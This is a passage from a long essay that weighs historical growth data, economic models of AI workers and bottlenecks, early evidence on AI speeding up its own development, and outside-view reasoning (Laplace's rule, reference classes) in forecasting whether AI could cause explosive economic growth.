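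The appendix to Kremer's paper shows how much estimates of early world population can differ. McEvedy and Jones put the population in 4000 BC at 7 million, whereas the ecologist Edward Deevey put it at 86.5 million. For the year 1, McEvedy and Jones gave 170 million, while the middle of the demographer John Durand's range is 300 million.

The second difference determines whether the estimates show growth speeding up between the invention of farming and the modern era. If there were 170 million people in the year 1, population grew by about 0.037 per cent a year over the previous 10,000 years and by 0.073 per cent a year over the next 1,600, so the rate doubled. If there were 300 million, the rates were 0.043 and 0.037 per cent, so growth did not speed up.

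Kremer partly anticipated this criticism. He points out that random errors should hide the pattern he found. If someone underestimates the population at one date, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so a small population seems to go with rapid growth, the opposite of his pattern. He adds that McEvedy and Jones thought population levelled off after each great invention, so they had no reason to draw a hyperbola. These replies make it unlikely that the estimates are biased towards his theory. But information is still missing for the years from 5000 BC to AD 1500, where his theory and its rivals differ most.

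The value of *b* is fragile for the same reason. When Garfinkel fitted the formula to population figures up to 1700, he got a range from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0 (steady growth) but excludes Kremer's value of 1. Garfinkel gives this result little weight because the data are poor. He also reports that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters is set using more recent data.

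Roodman replied in a comment on the post that it hardly matters whether *b* is 1, because growth accelerates towards infinity at any value above 0, although more slowly at lower values. He is right about the mathematics, but the lower end of Garfinkel's range is below 0, so the figures before 1700 do not establish that growth was accelerating.

### One transition or a long acceleration

The ancient data may not settle the question, but everyone accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel thinks that a single change, spread over a few centuries, explains the evidence at least as well as a trend of accelerating growth that began with farming. Before then, almost all energy came from plants and animals, most people were uneducated, and hardly anyone did organised research, and all of that was different afterwards. Part of the rise in population after 1500 may also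 have come from the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas, a lucky event that could happen only once.

Garfinkel argues against relying on population alone by imagining the world of 10,000 BC with the same tools and customs but as many people as today. If the number of people mattered most, these billions of hunter-gatherers could soon have faster economic growth than we do, which he finds hard to believe. Roodman answers that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, so the theory already includes them. Economists do define technology that way, but the definition doesn't settle whether institutions and culture improved because there were more people or for some other reason.

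DeLong (2013), *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, argues that the great break people expect from technology already happened in the long 19th century, and that we may never again see such a profound change happen so quickly.

Christiano defended the view that growth has sped up over the long run in the comments on Garfinkel's post. Suppose the economy grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years. If population had grown that much to reach 170 million in the year 1, only about 13,000 people would have been alive in 10,000 BC. That is too few, so growth must have been slower at first. But he accepts that the argument depends on the doubtful figure for the year 1. If the economy merely doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth over the earlier period, which is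 quite possible.

Christiano also thinks that smooth acceleration is the simpler theory. Someone who says that energy, education, law and science all changed the growth rate has to explain why they changed together, since separate changes at different times would look smooth over the long run. Garfinkel replies that one change may have led to another. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade raised English wages, and high wages and cheap coal then made it worth inventing machines to save labour. Garfinkel considers the two accounts about equally plausible. Roodman, who built the most careful model of continuous acceleration, accepts that growth may have come in bursts and that the last one may already be over.

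### What either shape implies for a forecast

Karnofsky had cited Roodman's work in support of his own predictions, but in *A note on historical economic growth* he argues that they would not change much if Garfinkel were right. Whether growth has followed a hyperbola or a series of growth modes, it was far slower in the past than it is now. Both accounts therefore contradict the premise of an objection people sometimes make, that predictions of transformative AI need exceptional proof because they would break a pattern of constant growth. Karnofsky concedes that his case would be somewhat weaker with growth modes, because there is no strong reason to expect them to arrive on any particular schedule.

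He is right about constant growth. Nobody in this dispute thinks that the world economy grew by 2 or 3 per cent a year in the Middle Ages. Garfinkel says that someone fully convinced that growth comes in separate modes could infer from the two past jumps that at least one more is more likely than not. But he sets no date for it, and he is considering the next several centuries. AI Impacts notes that if history consists of modes, growth may stay slower than the hyperbolic trend until a new mode begins, and then become much faster.

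Christiano prefers to think in doublings of the economy, and suggests that growth has some chance of speeding up with each one, so forecasters should allow for that in the next doubling too. At 3 per cent growth, the world economy will double about once between now and 2050. In his list of past doublings, six of the nine after the first were faster than the one before. The last two were slower, and he accepts that decades of stagnation should make us expect more stagnation.

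Even if growth is hyperbolic, it need not speed up much in that time. If *b* is 0.5 and growth starts at today's 3 per cent, the rate will rise to about 4.7 per cent by 2050. The economy will then be about 2.4 times its present size, compared with twice under steady growth. For 2050 to be radically different, the growth rate would have to rise much faster than this curve implies, either by catching up with the trend that Roodman fitted or by jumping to a new growth mode.

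## Whether AI that replaces labour breaks the comparison

The usual explanation for how growth could rise that fast is AI that can do people's work. Steam engines and computers took over some tasks and left the rest to workers, whose number depends on how many children people have. If AI could do nearly every task, a country could enlarge its workforce by buying more computers and robots. People who make this argument mostly accept that ordinary inventions do not speed up growth, but they think a substitute for labour would be an exception.

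Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy sets out the argument at length, and the 2023 review by Erdil and Besiroglu gives a shorter version. Both concern what would happen if AI could do nearly all tasks. Today's AI cannot do many of them, especially physical ones, so the argument does not apply directly to chatbots.

### Labour that money can buy

Suppose a country keeps making laptops and handing them out. In this example of Davidson's, output rises at first, but eventually there is nobody left to use another laptop. A standard equation has the same property:

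*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *K* is capital, such as machines and buildings, and *L* is labour. With these exponents, doubling capital alone raises output by only 23 per cent. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, because the country could build a second copy of every workplace and staff it.

AI workers would restore the link between output and labour that the demographic transition broke. Higher output would pay for more AI workers, which would produce more output and new ideas, as extra people did in Kremer's account of earlier history.

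Erdil and Besiroglu write the economy with AI workers as

*Y* = *A* × *K*^β

where *K* now includes AI workers as well as machines, and β measures how strongly output responds to them. Suppose output rises by 1 per cent and people invest the same share of it as before. They can afford 1 per cent more machines and AI workers, which raises output by β per cent. They can also afford 1 per cent more research. Because ideas get harder to find, this eventually improves technology by only λ/φ per cent, or about 0.32. The first 1 per cent of growth has then led to a further β + 0.32 per cent. If that total is above 1, each round of growth is larger than the last. So growth speeds up when

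λ/φ + β > 1

Without AI workers, *K* contains only machines and β is about 0.3. The total is 0.62, so an extra 1 per cent of output leads to a further 0.62 per cent, then 0.38 per cent, until the effect dies away. Lasting growth has to come from outside the loop, for instance from a rising number of researchers. With AI workers, doubling *K* could double output, which would make β 1 and the total 1.32. The loop would still speed up growth at any β above 0.68.

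The calculation therefore already allows for the usual objection that ideas are getting harder to find. A better objection is that some inputs, such as land and energy, might be hard to increase. If they accounted for less than about a third of production, β would stay above 0.68. But their share could rise as AI workers became plentiful and land did not. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people build on only about 1.5 per cent of the habitable land and use a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which leaves room for the economy to become about 100 times larger. At 30 per cent growth a year, the economy would reach that size in less than 18 years, so the limit would end explosive growth but not prevent it from starting.

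Davidson accepts that in one sense he is claiming that this time is different, because research on AI would have to pay off far better than the average research of the past century. In another sense he is claiming that "this time will be the same", since labour would again grow with output, as it did for most of history. A forecaster who distrusts the ancient population figures has reason to discount this second claim, but can't dismiss the whole argument on those grounds, because another version of it uses no ancient data.

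### Fast growth from cheap AI workers

In that version, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that technology never improves. People simply divide their investment between machines and AI workers, and the result depends on what an AI worker costs. The economy grows by more than 30 per cent a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that people invest. Growth can be this fast because a machine that costs little and does a full-time job soon earns enough to pay for another.

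Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that an AI worker would cost $15,000, based on the price of computing in 2023 and a guess that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, explosive growth would require people to invest 20 per cent of output, which is in line with past saving rates in Western countries. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, which is also possible, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produced. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case. They add that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years, which would bring $150,000 down to less than $10,000 in ten years.

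The estimate leaves out robots, and a spot-welding robot alone costs around $100,000. It also ignores the rise in chip prices that would follow if everyone wanted AI workers at once. The calculation shows how much depends on the cost of a worker that nobody has built, but it is weak evidence that the cost will be low.

Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI that can do most or all tasks arrives this century. Davidson puts the chance at more than one in three, given such AI. He also gives such AI a more than 30 per cent chance of arriving in time, which implies an overall chance of explosive growth by 2100 of over 10 per cent. Elsewhere in his report he puts that overall chance at about 30 per cent. The two figures are compatible, because over 10 per cent is only a lower bound, but the gap between them shows how loosely the models constrain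 the forecast.

### Why earlier inventions did not have this effect

Electricity, cars and computers changed daily life without lifting growth above its trend, so AI might do the same. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this argument for most technologies. For example, they think fusion power would be valuable but do not expect it to cause explosive growth. They make an exception for AI that matches people at most or all tasks, because labour is the one major input to production that people cannot increase by investing more. They think it very unlikely that we can infer from the record of earlier inventions that such AI would fail to speed up growth.

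The argument that AI breaks the comparison is a good one for AI that replaces so much labour that people are no longer the scarce input. If AI does a third of the tasks in an office, people would still be the scarce input, so the record of electricity and computers still looks like the right guide.

Earlier machines also replaced labour, however, and for two centuries they replaced more and more of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from a simple model by the economist Joseph Zeira in which this should have made growth accelerate. If machines do a share α of tasks, growth of output per person is

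growth = growth of technology / (1 − α)

Suppose technology in the model improves by 1.4 per cent a year. Growth is then 2 per cent a year when machines do 30 per cent of tasks, 2.8 per cent when they do 50 per cent, and 14 per cent when they do 90 per cent. Machines do a far larger share of tasks now than in 1900, yet growth has stayed near 2 per cent, so something is wrong with the model.

Davidson's explanation is bottlenecks. If machines make bread and cheese almost instantly but a person still assembles each sandwich, the number of sandwiches depends on how fast people can assemble them. Similarly, tractors and fertiliser made food cheap, but people wanted only so much of it, so farming shrank to a small share of the economy and further improvements in it now add little to total growth.

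Aghion and his co-authors assume in their model that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the economy can grow steadily while the automated share approaches 100 per cent. In that case, people do less and less of the work but still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks they still do become expensive relative to the automated ones.

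This model fits the past well, and it also explains why the past is a limited guide here. It predicts steady growth when people automate the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If that fraction rises each year, say from a half to two thirds to three quarters, growth speeds up. Davidson considers a rising fraction about as plausible as a constant one. To use the model, a forecaster therefore has to know how quickly AI is taking over the remaining tasks, which long-run growth figures don't show.

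### How much a few remaining tasks matter

The effect of the remaining tasks depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. If it is above 1, enough of one thing can eventually replace the other, but if it is below 1, a shortage of one limits output however much there is of the other. At an elasticity of 0.5, output behaves like average speed on a journey. If a journey has ten one-hour stages and five become instant, it takes five hours instead of ten, so the traveller is only twice as fast. If nine become instant, she is ten times as fast. In the same way, making half of all tasks free at most doubles output, and making 90 per cent free raises it at most tenfold.

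These limits assume that the same number of people go on doing the remaining tasks. In practice, workers no longer needed for their old tasks could move to the remaining ones. If everyone moved to the last stage of the journey, ten times as many people would work on it, it would take six minutes instead of an hour, and output would rise 100-fold. The table gives the largest possible rise in each case and shows how much smaller it is if tasks are even harder to substitute for one another.

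| Share of tasks made free | Workers stay, elasticity 0.5 | Workers move, elasticity 0.5 | Workers move, elasticity 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 16 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 32 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times | 89 times |

Even a tenfold rise in the size of the economy, spread evenly between 2026 and 2050, would mean growth of 10 per cent a year. If the rise took a single decade, growth would be about 26 per cent a year, close to the usual definition of explosive. Bottlenecks of this kind therefore limit how large the economy becomes, but they do not rule out a period of very fast growth before it reaches that limit.

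The figures are upper limits because they are calculated as if the automated tasks cost nothing. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that all the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US labour force. They take their range of elasticities, 0.45 to 0.87, from studies of how US firms substitute machines for workers. Those studies are a reasonable starting point, but nobody has measured how well the last tasks left to humans would substitute for everything else in an economy full of AI.

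The gains also arrive late. When workers stay where they are, making the first 10 per cent of tasks free raises output by at most 11 per cent, whereas going from 80 to 90 per cent doubles it. The growth statistics could therefore show very little for decades, whether AI was on its way to transforming the economy or about to get stuck at 70 per cent of tasks.

### How economists turn bottlenecks into forecasts

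Jones, who co-wrote the weak-links model, expects any acceleration to be slow because people would first have to automate the vast majority of the links. A post on Conversable Economist describes his essay as a case for modest effects over the next decade or two. Jones also warns in the essay that weak links could bring the dangers of AI forward even as they delay the benefits. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help a criminal break into a bank or a virology laboratory.

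*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) examines how automation has raised US productivity. It finds that machines have improved at a given task by at least 3 percentage points a year more than people have. At that rate, a machine only as good as a worker in 2026 would be twice as good as the worker by 2050. Automation therefore raises productivity mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. According to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, automation accounts for around half of past growth.

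Jones and Tonetti's forecasts vary enormously with their assumptions about AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their paper as predicting that output will be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. If the 4 per cent is the gain from AI, it adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. In the paper's fastest scenario, AI improves every task as quickly as Moore's Law improved computer chips, and growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, the blogger who reports this scenario in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects at least 30 per cent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. Jones and Tonetti label their paper preliminary and say that the numbers may change, but the range is wide because of the assumptions about AI, which better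 historical data would not settle.

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, among the lowest, is that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over in that time by the savings on that work. This method produces a small estimate whenever AI affects only a small part of the economy. If software accounts for 2 per cent of output, even unlimited free software would at first make a country only about 2 per cent richer. The method is a sensible way to value a tool that saves money on some tasks, but it can't show what would happen if AI did nearly all of them or sped up research.

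Aghion, one of the model's creators, and his colleagues Bunel and Jaravel reject the view that AI will have only moderate effects on productivity growth. One reason they give in *What AI means for growth and jobs* is that AI can automate the production of new ideas as well as goods.

### Whether some tasks will always need people

The bottleneck argument is strongest if there are some tasks AI will never do. Some may stay with humans because people prefer it. Computers play better chess than any person, but spectators still pay to watch people play. Patients and parishioners may also want a human carer or priest.

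Davidson doubts that such preferences alone would hold growth down. If most people insisted on human services but one group did not, that group's economy could grow explosively and eventually produce most of the world's output. He also points out that if reliance on human services stalled growth, nearly all spending would eventually go to them. Governments would then have to spend almost nothing on weapons or natural resources, which seems unlikely when their rivals could buy more of both. This argument is stronger for competing countries than for household spending.

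Laws could also keep people in certain jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such laws to delay automation but eventually fail, because the gains from breaking them would be so large. Their historical example is Britain, which tried to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s. People smuggled out machines and blueprints, skilled workers left illegally, and the government eventually repealed the laws. But Britain was trying to stop other countries from copying it. Restricting AI at home is a different problem, and the slow growth of nuclear power suggests that countries can sometimes hold a technology back for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu think arms control is a closer comparison than nuclear power, since governments would have a military reason to keep developing AI.

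### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

An economy-wide loop needs AI that can do nearly everything. A smaller loop might start sooner if AI companies used AI to make better AI. There is some evidence on this from 2026, though much of it comes from the companies themselves.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong this loop would have to be for AI progress to keep speeding up without any increase in researchers or computing power. Automating AI research completely would not guarantee this, because progress would still slow down if each improvement were sufficiently harder to find than the one before. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

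They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Algorithms have to become roughly 15 per cent more efficient to raise the score by one point. Efficiency and research effort have both about tripled each year, so a 15 per cent gain in efficiency takes roughly 15 per cent more effective research. A one-point gain must therefore make research about 15 per cent more productive to lead to another one-point gain.

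To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Since then, the score of Anthropic's models has risen by 16 points, and engineers at the company have reported getting four times as much done with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

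The direction of that conclusion is fairly sensitive to the inputs. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a separate survey of technical workers, people reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point. It also measures engineering rather than research as a whole, which needs computing power as well as labour. Other choices would raise the estimate or lower the threshold:

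- If the entire fourfold gain came in the last eight points, it would be 19 per cent a point, above the threshold.
- One estimate has algorithms becoming ten times as efficient each year instead of three. With everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would exceed it.

The result is therefore a reason to doubt that the loop is already sustaining itself, but it is very weak evidence about next year. In *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note from METR, a research group that assesses risks from advanced AI, two of the economists write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

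The companies' other figures point the same way but are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people went from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to having AI agents write whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the company says that Claude writes 80 per cent of its code, up from less than 5 per cent before early 2025. Its engineers also added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures are all self-reported. Code is an input to research, so eight times as much code could come with a much smaller increase in useful results. The engineers estimated that their productivity gain was only half as large as the increase in code.

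Anthropic also compared people and AI at choosing what to do next in a research project. Its model Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. That shows the company now finds AI much more useful, but not how much faster its research goes.

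AI may also be doing the easy parts first. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and cite several researchers who think such agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. AI companies' own tests give this some support. Their models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but often fail at complicated debugging. As in the journey example, if training an AI takes two steps and AI speeds up only one, the other soon limits overall progress. Progress would then speed up briefly and slow down again.

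Fast progress in AI doesn't prove that a self-sustaining loop of improvement has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a number like the reproduction number epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round. AI can improve rapidly while the number is still below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

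The wider economy has so far changed much less than the AI companies have. AI companies' revenue has been tripling each year, while in a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Davidson noted in 2021 that explosive growth should appear in one sector before it shows up in national statistics, as manufacturing grew quickly before the Industrial Revolution affected total output. AI is now a sector growing in this way, though many small sectors have grown very fast for a time without changing total growth.

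Part of the gap is the usual delay in adoption. But Cunningham and colleagues also think it plausible that AI could speed up its own development in a narrow way, becoming much better at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. Its ability to run a building site or a hospital ward might improve far more slowly. AI research could then break from its historical pattern while the economy kept growing steadily.

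## Which past cases to count, and how much proof a break needs

A forecaster who thinks AI might speed up its own development still has to decide how much weight to give a few months of company figures against the historical record. That depends on how unlikely a break from past patterns is, judging by the record alone. She can use the same history to estimate the chance of a break by 2050 at above 10 per cent or at a small fraction of 1 per cent, depending on which past cases she counts and in what unit.

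### A rule for estimating rare events

If something has never happened in the years for which we have records, its base rate is zero, but few people would conclude that it is impossible. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace approached this problem by imagining someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far. If an event has happened in *s* of the past *n* periods, his rule of succession says:

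chance in the next period = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that the event has the same unknown chance in every period, and that the observer at first considered every value of that chance equally likely. In effect, it adds two imaginary periods, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. After three sunrises, the rule gives a 4 in 5 chance of a fourth.

US output per person stayed close to its 2 per cent growth trend for about fifteen decades after 1870. Laplace's rule of succession adds two imaginary decades to this record, one with a break and one without, which makes the chance of a break in the next decade 1/17, or about 6 per cent. Without the imaginary break, the estimate would be zero.

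A forecaster could instead count the transitions to farming and to industry. Both happened within the last 10,000 years or so, and two events in 100 centuries give an estimate of 3/102, or about 3 per cent a century. If she starts with the first modern humans, the period grows to about 3,000 centuries and the estimate drops to 3/3,002, or 0.1 per cent a century. The longer period makes another transition look nearly 30 times less likely, although she has learned nothing new about farming or industry.

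Both starting points skew the count. Starting 10,000 years ago, just as people were taking up farming, is almost sure to make transitions look common. Starting 300,000 years ago makes them look rarer, because it includes a very long time when few people were alive to invent anything.

Counts over decades and counts over centuries also measure different events. A lasting slowdown would end the 2 per cent trend, but it would not be a change on the scale of the invention of farming.

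### Counting in doublings instead of years

The forecaster could also measure time by economic growth. Yudkowsky, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, quotes a version of Hanson's growth modes that gives the doubling times. Hunters doubled in number every 230,000 years from 2 million BC, and farmers every 860 years from 4700 BC. From about 1730 the economy doubled every 58 years, and it now doubles about every 15 years.

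That makes about nine doublings under hunting, seven or eight under farming and eleven under industry, if the doubling time fell from 58 years to 15 around 1903. Two transitions in 27 doublings give a chance of 3/29, or about 10 per cent, of a transition in each doubling. At 3 per cent growth, the next doubling will be complete by about 2050.

| What the forecaster counts | Breaks so far | Chance in the next period | Chance by 2050 |
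|---|---|---|---|
| Decades since 1870 | 0 in 15 | 6% a decade | 13% |
| Centuries since farming began | 2 in 100 | 3% a century | 0.7% |
| Centuries since the first modern humans | 2 in 3,000 | 0.1% a century | 0.02% |
| Doublings since 2 million BC | 2 in 27 | 10% a doubling | 10% |

Doublings are the right unit if growth creates the chances for a transition, for example because more people and wealth lead to more inventions. On that view, something as important as farming was about as likely to appear during one 230,000-year doubling among hunters as during a 20-year doubling today. Centuries are the better unit if transitions depend on something that changes at the same speed in every era, such as the climate. So even a forecaster who wants to rely only on the record needs a theory of what causes transitions before she can count them.

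### Estimating AGI from effort alone

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applies this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since received only annual reports on how much effort went into the field and whether it had produced AGI. He asks what chance this person should give of AGI being developed by 2036.

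By the end of 2020, researchers had failed for 64 years. Given that record, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success at 1/66 for the next year and about 20 per cent by 2036. Davidson rejects these estimates because the rule would also have given a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year of research, and 91 per cent within ten years. Anyone who knows how long ambitious projects take would have started with a much lower estimate.

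He therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/*N*. After *n* years of failure, the simplest version of his formula is

chance next year = 1 / (*N* + *n*)

Laplace's rule sets *N* to 2. Davidson's central choice is 300, which gives an even chance of success within about 300 years. After 64 failures, the yearly chance falls only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who expected a very long project learns little from those failures. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 4 per cent. If AGI does not arrive this year, the same formula gives about 6 per cent by the end of 2050.

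The result depends mainly on *N*, which Davidson bases on four reference classes.

| Reference class | Suggested chance in the first year | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; cautious estimate 1 in 300; optimistic estimate 1 in 50 | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
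| Major technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

He lists 11 successes in the most relevant class, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so his cautious estimate assumes much slower progress. The mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI least. The class of transformative developments contains only two events, and he admits there may be no past development as large as AGI.

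If scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, a generous estimate of each one's chances would imply that several should arrive every decade, which hardly anyone expects. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* similarly argues that the method should work equally well for mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality.

Davidson also shows how much the choice of unit matters. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and every year since then counts as a failure, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 0.2 per cent. Hardly any technological progress took place in most of those years, so he also tries weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as only 139 to 220 modern ones, and the chance rises to about 3 per cent.

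Davidson then measures effort directly. The number of AI papers was growing by about 11 per cent a year, while American research as a whole had grown by 4.3 per cent. If each 1 per cent increase in the total work done on AI has the same chance of producing AGI, the central estimate for 2036 doubles to 8 per cent. A version based on the computing power used to train the largest AI systems gives 15 per cent. He combines the versions, gives some initial weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and gets about 8 per cent by 2036 (range 1 to 18) and 20 per cent by 2100 (range 5 to 35).

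Davidson acknowledges that these ranges reflect his own judgement at nearly every step. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the report, calls the method useless because research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success could tell us anything about later ones. Davidson's partial answer is that his method doesn't require research to consist of separate trials. He compared his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The two models gave different results for the early decades but later came within a factor of two of each other.

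The method also ignores evidence about how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term estimates too high, since the best systems were far less capable than people. AI has improved a lot since then, so the same omission could now make them too low. The report is most useful against people who argue that AGI must be far off because researchers have failed to build it for seventy years. That failure is weak evidence of a long wait unless someone already expected quick success.

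### When the outside view works

Laplace's rule and Davidson's report are both attempts to forecast AI from outside, without examining the technology. The best evidence for this approach comes from much smaller projects. In one experiment, people who described exactly when and where they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group, asked only when they would finish, said four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days early but finished only one day early. When asked when they usually finished, they said one day early.

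The psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments further supported the outside view. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, studied the research on these tournaments and at first concluded that people should use the outside view far more than they naturally do.

Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued since at least 2005 about whether the method also works for events with no close precedent. In an email exchange that year, Hanson proposed using past predictions of events that the forecaster called unprecedented as the reference class. Researchers could count how often such events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that someone who invents a class after the argument has begun will choose one that supports the answer she already favors. He asked why Hanson did not choose predictions by people whose names end in N. He thought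 an outside view requires an obvious reference class, such as the other curriculum teams in Kahneman's story, and that none exists for the arrival of AI.

In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson nevertheless used his growth modes as a reference class. He argued that people rely too much on detailed stories about how AI will develop and forget how quickly errors compound. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right provided the earlier steps are right, the whole story has only about a 33 per cent chance of being right.

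Yudkowsky called disputes over which past cases to count "reference class tennis". Hanson put advanced AI in a class with farming and industry, and predicted much faster growth across the whole economy. A writer on the website LessWrong put the idea of advanced AI in a class with prophecies of a new world, which he said had never come true. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the start of human design, which suggest that forecasts of more of the same will be badly wrong. Each class leads to a different forecast, and nobody can show from the past cases alone which class AI belongs in.

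Yudkowsky compares a good outside view to drawing balls from a barrel. After hundreds of draws, we know what the barrel contains, and the next ball comes from the same barrel. Essays by the same student are similar enough to treat this way, but farming and self-improving AI may not be. He therefore prefers to reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion, and had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's detailed arguments. He sees the inside and outside views as two ends of a scale. A forecaster at the outside end relies on simple features that have proved useful in many cases, while one at the inside end relies on a longer chain of reasoning and on concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement". Hanson wanted to know how well forecasters who used those concepts had done before.

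Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about reference classes, because two or three very different transitions cannot support a confident estimate. But as Hanson points out, Yudkowsky's alternative, causal reasoning about a machine that does not yet exist, is hard to check, and the vaguer its predictions are, the less a forecaster can learn from whether they come true.

### Several methods under one name

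Kokotajlo later changed his mind about the term "outside view". His *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) lists the methods that people call by that name. Some people count how often something happened in a reference class of similar events, which is the original meaning. Others extend a trend, defer to experts, average several methods, correct for a bias by guesswork, or just feel that a prediction sounds too strange. He guesses that only about 20 per cent of uses involve a reference class, and says that the other methods benefit from a reputation they don't deserve. One well-known model of AI timelines is on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

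He recommends that people drop the term and name the method they are using. One reviewer of the post replied that people misuse the word "truth" too, and that asking what someone means would be enough. Another still finds the distinction helpful, because looking for patterns differs from looking for mechanisms, though he agrees that neither is always better.

The advice is useful here because arguments from history use several of these methods. Extending the 2 per cent growth line is trend extrapolation. Comparing AI with steam, electricity and computers is analogy, which Kokotajlo describes as a reference class with lower standards. The AI Impacts survey of 38 technology trends is much closer to a real reference class, although it measures sudden jumps in single technologies, not changes in the whole economy. These are three separate arguments, and the experiments on shopping and essays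 support only the third.

### Who has to prove what

People often say that a forecast of transformative AI this century is so extreme that it needs exceptionally strong evidence. Karnofsky suggests, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, that people who react this way usually have a simple comparison in mind. When a founder says her start-up will be the next Google, for example, a listener thinks of the huge number of start-ups that weren't and starts from a low probability. The founder then has to explain what makes her company different.

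Karnofsky applies this to his own claim of a 15 to 30 per cent chance that this century is the most important in history. If people have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries and will last as long again, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total. Only one can be the most important, so any given century has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance.

He replies that this century is plainly not a typical one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that people will start a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 10,000 years. The average chance of it starting in any one of those 100 centuries is then 1 in 1,000. This is at the top of the earlier range, but he concedes that it is still about 100 times lower than the chance he claims. To close the gap, he points to other unusual features of the present, such as how recently AI research began.

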